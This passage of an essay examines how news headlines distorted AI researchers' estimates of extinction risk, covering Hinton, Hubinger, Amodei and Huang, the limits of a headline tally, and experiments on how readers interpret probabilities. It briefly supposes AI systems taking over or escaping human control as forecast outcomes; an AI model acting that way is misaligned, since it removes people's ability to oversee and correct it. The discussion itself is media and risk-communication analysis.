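The two men's statements changed in different ways, probably because Hinton spoke on live radio and Hubinger wrote a short public post that was easy to quote. Writers who hadn't heard the radio programme had to rely on the first report, so when the Guardian added a 30-year timeframe, four other outlets in the tally printed it too. Most articles about Hubinger's post were more accurate than their headlines. The mistakes in those headlines varied by outlet, which suggests that editors made them separately while shortening the same sentence.

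The extinction rows differ mostly because the speakers named different outcomes. A headline about AI killing all humans was accurate for Hubinger, who wrote those words, and a reasonable paraphrase of Hinton's answer, but it would have misrepresented Amodei. Counting "AI kills us all" headlines therefore doesn't measure how many are wrong. All nine headlines about Hubinger correctly refer to extinction, but they have problems with the figure, the deadline and the speaker.

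The wording probably also mattered. "A 25% chance that things go really, really badly" is vivid, includes the number and fits in a headline, so an editor had little reason to rewrite it. "Not really, 10% to 20%" makes no sense without the question, so someone had to add the event that the odds referred to.

### Why the tally can't give a rate

The search words influenced the results. The searches for Hinton's *Today* interview contained phrases about extinction, which favours headlines with similar phrases and inflates the count of seven out of eight. Both searches for Amodei contained "25%", which favours headlines with a percentage, and every headline they found had one. Search engines also tend to return some outlets more often than others, and they miss stories that have disappeared from the web.

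The headlines about Hubinger have a different bias. Many of them came up earlier because they contained an interesting mistake or handled the estimate unusually well, so dull, roughly accurate headlines are under-represented. Each outlet also counts only once. Axios ran at least three headlines about AI killing people that week, and the tally includes only the one on the "extinction debate". This choice barely matters, because all three refer to extinction and none has a figure or a deadline.

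Even without these biases, 21 headlines would be too few for a reliable estimate. Seven of them, or a third, mention both a percentage and extinction. If the 21 were a random sample, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 17% to 55%. They aren't, so the uncertainty is even greater. The tally can illustrate how headlines change a statement, but it's not enough to estimate how often they do.

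### What a proper study would need

To measure how often the framing appears, a researcher should start with every story about a given statement in a news archive over a fixed period, instead of with search results. The search terms should be neutral, such as the speaker's name and "AI", because "extinction" or "25%" would select the framing being measured. Paywalls would be less of an obstacle than they were for Allaham and colleagues, since a headline is usually visible even when the article isn't. The archive would have to keep the original headlines, because editors sometimes change them after publication.

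A better design would also include many statements about extinction and many about milder or vaguer outcomes. Hubinger's post and Amodei's summit answer differ in the outcome, the number, the year and the speaker's fame, so comparing those two cases can't show which of these differences influenced the headlines. Someone would first have to code each original statement from a recording or transcript, including the interviewer's question. Two people should then code the headlines independently. In the 27-country study, the two human coders had an agreement score of 0.97, where 1 is perfect agreement, but they were sorting effects into categories, which may be easier than deciding whether "destroy humanity" means extinction.

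Counting a story once, however many outlets reprint it, measures how often editors choose a framing. Measuring how often readers see that framing requires counting every copy, ideally weighted by its audience. A news agency story printed in 200 newspapers would be a single choice but could reach millions of people.

The study would also need a larger sample. If the true share is about a third, a random sample needs roughly 1.96² × 0.33 × 0.67 ÷ 0.05², or 340 headlines, to estimate it to within five percentage points. That is manageable for headlines about known statements, but measuring how common the framing is in AI news generally is much harder. If only 2.8% of AI articles mention existential risk, a researcher would have to go through about 12,000 articles to find 340 that do, and most of those might give no odds.

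## Are these changes fair shorthand, or do they mislead readers?

When a reporter rounds a range or leaves out a word such as "around", readers usually lose little, because most people who give odds of an AI catastrophe admit that they are guessing. Changing the outcome or deadline matters more, because it credits the speaker with a claim he never made, which readers may believe, act on or later hold against him. Experiments on headlines and probabilities broadly support this view, though only some involved AI.

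### Huang's 0% and Hinton's 10%

Jensen Huang's company, Nvidia, makes the chips that power the best-known AI models. In a July interview with Axios, *Jensen Huang is AI's anti-doom evangelist* (2026), he called the idea that AI would end humanity "complete nonsense". The quoted remark included no number or date.

Jensen Huang gave both a date and a probability in September, ten days after Coxon resigned. "2030 is not going to be the end of the world," he says in CBS News' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI extinction warnings as "doomsday narratives"*, and he put the chance at 0%. He used that date because he was answering Coxon's warning about the end of the decade.

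Hinton has usually given his 10% to 20% without a deadline, though he accepted one of ten years on *Newsnight*. NDTV Profit contrasted his 10–20% for "catastrophic harm" with Huang's 0% for AI destroying the world by 2030, which is a different event with a different deadline. Both men could be right. If nobody builds a dangerous enough system before 2031, the chance of extinction by 2030 could be practically zero while the chance over the century is 10% or more.

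Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang says there is '0% chance' AI destroys the world* kept Huang's deadline in its headline but presented his remark as a response to Hubinger, whose estimate covered a decade. It also described Hubinger as Anthropic's former alignment lead. The subheading, "What about by 2031?", is a joke but also a good question for Huang.

Reporters altered Huang's claim too:

- Hindustan Times' *0 per cent chance* left 2030 out of its headline and first lines, so a claim about the next four years became a claim about all time. The full quotation further down includes the year. Since Huang had called the end of humanity "complete nonsense" in July, he might accept the broader version.
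- Whiteside, in *How Jensen Huang sees AI safety, innovation*, reported him as saying it was "completely false" that humanity would be gone in a decade. Even if he did say "decade", this doesn't contradict Hubinger, who thought humanity could well survive it.
- Geo News turned 0% into "virtually no chance", which is easier to defend than what he said.

An earlier headline made Huang sound less certain. Kundu's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang admits he doesn't know whether AI will eventually destroy humanity* reported that the podcaster Joe Rogan had asked Huang about Musk's 20%. According to the article, Huang declined to answer directly but made it clear that he didn't believe the apocalyptic predictions. The closest he came to the admission in the headline was saying, in answer to a question about national security, that nobody really knows how AI will affect our lives.

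Huang discussed Hinton on the New York Times podcast *The Ezra Klein Show* on 23 September. *Enough predictions* (Scribner, 2026) reported that Klein asked about Hinton's estimate of a 10% to 20% chance that AI causes "societal collapse". Huang answered that the 10% was "not grounded on science", adding, "Just because it comes from a scientist doesn't make it scientific." *Don't ship the product* (Dina, 2026) described the estimate as a 10% chance of "societal destruction" and reported that Huang called Hinton's statements irresponsible. Huang cited Hinton's old advice to stop training radiologists as evidence of Hinton's poor judgement.

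Scribner linked to Hinton's CNN interview, where the anchor had asked about AI wiping out humanity. This time the outcome became milder, changing from extinction to the collapse of society, which most people could survive. Two reporters used similar words, so the change may have come from Klein's question. By 30 November the outcome had changed back to extinction. *AI教父辛顿公开反驳黄仁勋* (2026), in the Chinese business newspaper 21世纪经济报道, describes the disputed prediction as a 10% possibility of human extinction.

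Hinton conceded much of Huang's point about science when he called his own range a gut feeling. Motives don't show whether either man is right, but Hinton also told NDTV that people who see no chance of harm, like Huang, "have a large financial interest" in not slowing AI down. CBS News had asked Huang why Americans should trust him given his company's incentives, and he replied that Nvidia's success depends on safe products.

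Hinton gave a fuller answer in an interview that the Guardian published on 13 October. In the extract in Common Dreams' *Godfather of AI Denounces Trump as a ‘Corrupt, Senile Felon’*, he says that nobody would board a bus after hearing that it had a 10% chance of crashing. He adds that he gives numbers to show that the risk is serious. Ajker Patrika also uses the example of a bus crashing, while DoNews uses a car that might overturn. The change does no harm, since people would refuse to get into the car too.

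According to the summary of Constantin (2026) in *We're creating alien beings*, Hinton also joined 400 scientists in calling for a global body to contain AI. In late November he responded to Huang's charge of irresponsibility by saying it would be irresponsible for researchers who believe that AI threatens humanity to keep quiet.

The two men agree that no scientific method produced the 10%, but disagree about whether Hinton should say it in public. Huang thinks frightening predictions do harm, for example by scaring young people away from college because they expect AI to take their jobs. But his 0% isn't a measurement either. Because it only runs to 2030, it is easier to defend than a 0% for all time. People know more about the systems they will have by then than about later ones, and even Hubinger thinks present models pose little risk.

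Readers also can't reliably infer a person's policy views from a low number. Huang, who put the odds at 0%, opposes new regulations, but he told Klein that if labs can't contain their experiments, "we have to shut the labs down". He also supported outside safety auditors.

### The case that little is lost

Hinton's bus comparison suggests a good defence of loose reporting. If he gives a number to make people take the risk seriously, a report succeeds when its readers do so. Someone who refuses to board a bus with a 10% chance of crashing would also refuse at 5% or 20%, whether the crash would kill every passenger or only most of them. On this view, "10% to 20%" and "as high as 20%" serve the same purpose, and so do "wipe us out" and "take over".

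The estimates are also too rough to need exact reporting. Hinton's is a gut feeling, and Christiano's can change from one day to the next, so rounding them loses no information.

Some coverage also makes the danger sound smaller. "Societal collapse" is milder than what Hinton told *The Diary of a CEO*, Turkish reports added several years to Coxon's warning, and a Windows Central headline presented Amodei's 25% as the chance of job losses and security risks. If journalists err in both directions, the public could end up with roughly the right impression.

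These arguments work well for changed numbers but less well for changed outcomes, because a person can be vague about how likely an outcome is and still be clear about which outcome he means. Replacing one outcome with another matters little in Hinton's case, but Christiano gives separate odds for takeover and for most people dying, and Amodei avoids the word "extinction" when he gives his 25%.

The claim that the errors cancel out is also doubtful, because one reader rarely sees them all. A Turkish article with the opposite error doesn't correct the impression of someone who read only that there was a 10% chance of extinction by 2030. The errors in the headlines about Hinton and Hubinger weren't evenly balanced either. Every changed deadline made the disaster sound sooner or added a date the speaker hadn't given.

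Hinton's comparison also implies a time limit, the length of the bus journey, and a 10% chance of the same crash is much less alarming over a longer period. If a bus had a 10% chance of crashing on each trip, a commuter who took it twice a day would have about a 65% chance of being in a crash within a working week (1 − 0.9^10), and few people would ride it. If the bus instead had a 10% chance of crashing at some point in fifteen years of service, at 5,000 trips a year, the risk on any one trip would be about 1 in 700,000, and most people would ride it without worrying.

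### What a changed event or deadline costs

A reader who has the wrong date or event in mind may support the wrong response to AI, even if the percentage is correct. Someone who believes in a 10% chance of extinction by 2030 might think that only an emergency halt could help, while someone who believes in a 10% chance over a century would see time for research, treaties and better regulation. Similarly, if the danger is mostly people misusing AI, controls on who can use it may be the best response, but they would do little against a system that escapes human control.

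Readers also can't check a forecast if a report leaves out its date. Huang told Klein that the doomers' track record is "literally horrible", and his evidence about radiologists is fair because Hinton gave a date, which lets readers compare his forecast with what happened. In 2016, Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would do better within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten.

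A record of these estimates is fair only if it contains what people said. On 1 January 2031, a critic who relies on the "by 2030" version of Hubinger's estimate will count it as a failure, although his ten-year period will have more than five and a half years left. Huang's 0% will seem to have been proved right against Hinton, though the two never disagreed about 2030.

However, survival would be weaker evidence than either side might claim, and nobody would be left to confirm Hubinger's fear if it came true. Suppose a reader thinks the true chance of extinction over the decade is equally likely to be 10% or 0%. If humanity is still here in September 2036, the reader should lower the probability of the 10% view from 50% to 0.9 ÷ 1.9, or about 47%. The change is small because both views made survival likely.

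A correct deadline is therefore more useful for judging how urgent a claim is than for testing it afterwards. Conditions are easier to check. If a reporter writes that Geoffrey Irving's 50% applies only if someone creates superintelligence, readers can at least watch for that to happen, which they wouldn't know to do if the report left the condition out.

### Critics who reject the numbers altogether

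Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists sceptical of AI forecasts, would object to these odds even if journalists always reported them accurately. In their 2024 essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they consider three ways to justify a probability: counting how often something has happened in similar cases, as insurers do with car accidents; deriving it from a well-tested theory, as physicists might with an asteroid's path; and relying on personal judgement. The first two are unavailable for human extinction from AI, because there are no similar cases to count and no theory predicts when it would happen. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments have no good reason to treat anyone's personal judgement on this question as authoritative.

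Shendruk quotes their view that forecasters' hunches are no more credible than "yours or ours or anyone else's". She contrasts p(doom) with the chance of rain, which is based on physics and centuries of records, and the risk of dying in a plane crash, which is based on a hundred years of data. She says only a famous expert's reputation supports p(doom), so "we're being asked to trust the source, not the method."

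Distorting these odds still matters, even if they mean little to begin with.

When a figure rests only on someone's judgement, the words that reveal this are the most informative part of the statement. Readers need Hinton's "just gut" to judge how much to rely on his 10% to 20%, and a reporter who leaves it out makes the range look like a measurement. The sceptics therefore have even more reason than the believers to want the hedges kept.

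Their argument is stronger against policy that relies on the numbers than against people who state them. If Hinton said only that the risk was serious, some listeners would take that to mean 1% and others 50%, and a reporter or editor might supply a figure anyway, as happened to LeCun. A rough number at least rules out some misunderstandings, and it can accurately describe what Hinton believes even if his belief is poorly supported.

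Isaac King objects that one figure hides several questions. A journalist can largely meet this objection by keeping the event, deadline and condition, but that does not address Narayanan and Kapoor's broader objection.

### Ten percent inside a lab and outside it

Even an exact quotation can mislead if the audience takes the number differently from the speaker, as Axios argued the day after Coxon resigned. Researchers may use a figure like 10% loosely, to express how unsure they are about an unprecedented technology, but hardly anyone would accept a one-in-ten risk from a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor. Axios asked readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety telling them before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft had a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe.

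An engineer who says a part fails 10% of the time has probably tested many parts, and one more test would hardly change the figure. A researcher who gives a 10% chance of extinction may mean that he can't rule it out but doesn't think it likely, and one surprising result might move him to 3% or 40%. The public is used to figures like the engineer's, so it may assume the researcher has far more evidence than he does.

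Axios gave no source for its account of how labs talk, though Christiano's warning about significant figures fits it. Hubinger's post fits it less well, since he also admitted that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. People who took his post as a safety alarm understood him correctly, but they could easily have misjudged how firmly he held the 10%.

### What experiments on readers have found

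Ecker, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2014), in *The Effects of Subtle Misinformation in News Headlines*, gave people articles that differed only in their headlines. One factual article reported that burglaries had risen by 0.2% in a year but fallen by 10% over a decade. Readers were better at remembering the details that matched their headline. But whichever headline they saw, they expected burglaries to fall the following year, so they had used the rest of the article to correct their impression.

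In one study, people read an opinion piece about genetically modified food that set an expert's reassurance against a layperson's fears. Those whose headline stressed the fears went on to expect more harm to public health. The researchers concluded that readers struggle to revise a first impression, even when the article should correct it.

This finding probably applies to AI odds too, since it concerns how people read news, whatever the topic. It applies best to stories such as Auton AI News's, where the headline attributed 10% by 2030 to Coxon, while the text attributed a timeframe of a decade to Hubinger. Stories about AI extinction are more like the opinion piece than the burglary figures, because readers have no statistics to correct themselves with. The experiment is less relevant to the Guardian's "30 years", which was in both the headline and the article, so careful reading couldn't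 have corrected it.

Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues (2005) asked pedestrians in Amsterdam, Athens, Berlin, Milan and New York what "a 30% chance of rain tomorrow" means. To a meteorologist, it means that rain follows on three out of ten days with conditions like today's. New York was the only city where a majority chose that meaning. In the European cities, the most common answer was that it would rain for 30% of the time, followed by rain in 30% of the area. The researchers recommended that forecasters say what the percentage refers to.

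This is only an analogy for AI, but a reader who makes the same mistake might take "a 10% chance that AI kills all humans" to mean that AI will kill a tenth of humanity, about 800 million people. That would be easy to confuse with the event in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, a disaster that kills at least 10% of the population. The researchers' remedy is also harder to apply to AI, because there is no set of planets like ours in which AI killed everyone one time in ten. The best a journalist can do is to say that the percentage expresses how strongly one person believes something will happen, and to specify the event.

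Readers' own estimates are unstable as well. In an experiment by Karger and colleagues, people gave much lower odds of human extinction from AI after seeing examples of very unlikely events. The participants were producing odds rather than reading somebody else's, but the result suggests that other numbers in an article, such as Yampolskiy's 99.99% or the odds of an asteroid strike, could affect how readers judge a quoted estimate.

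Journalists may drop the lower end of a range because they fear that uncertainty looks weak. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) tested that fear in five experiments, one of them on the BBC News website, with 5,780 people in total. The researchers showed some participants only a figure, on a subject such as immigration or global warming, and told others that the figure was uncertain. People noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the numbers and the source fell only slightly, and mostly when the researchers expressed the uncertainty in words rather than as a numerical range.

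By that evidence, readers would have trusted CryptoRank only slightly less if it had printed "10% to 25%" instead of 25%. The comparison is limited because the experiments used measurable quantities, such as the number of migrants, and nobody can measure the chance of extinction. A range around an official statistic shows the likely error, while Amodei's shows roughly how unsure he is, so readers might reasonably be more suspicious of it.

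The most direct evidence about AI headlines comes from Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants, who saw headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, about its present harms or about its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms such as biased systems, which concerned participants much more than extinction did.

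This weakens a common complaint about extinction stories. Shendruk argues that attention to our possible demise may leave us worrying less about the harm AI is already doing, and cites a database of more than 1,600 incidents. The participants in these experiments didn't react that way, although a survey can't show whether extinction stories lead politicians or newspapers to neglect present harms. The finding also gives some support to the case against loose reporting. If headlines about catastrophe make people more afraid of it, a reporter who turns "really, really badly" into "kills us all" may well change what readers fear. The experiments compared headlines on different subjects, so they can't show how much more frightening 10% by 2030 is than 10% within a decade.
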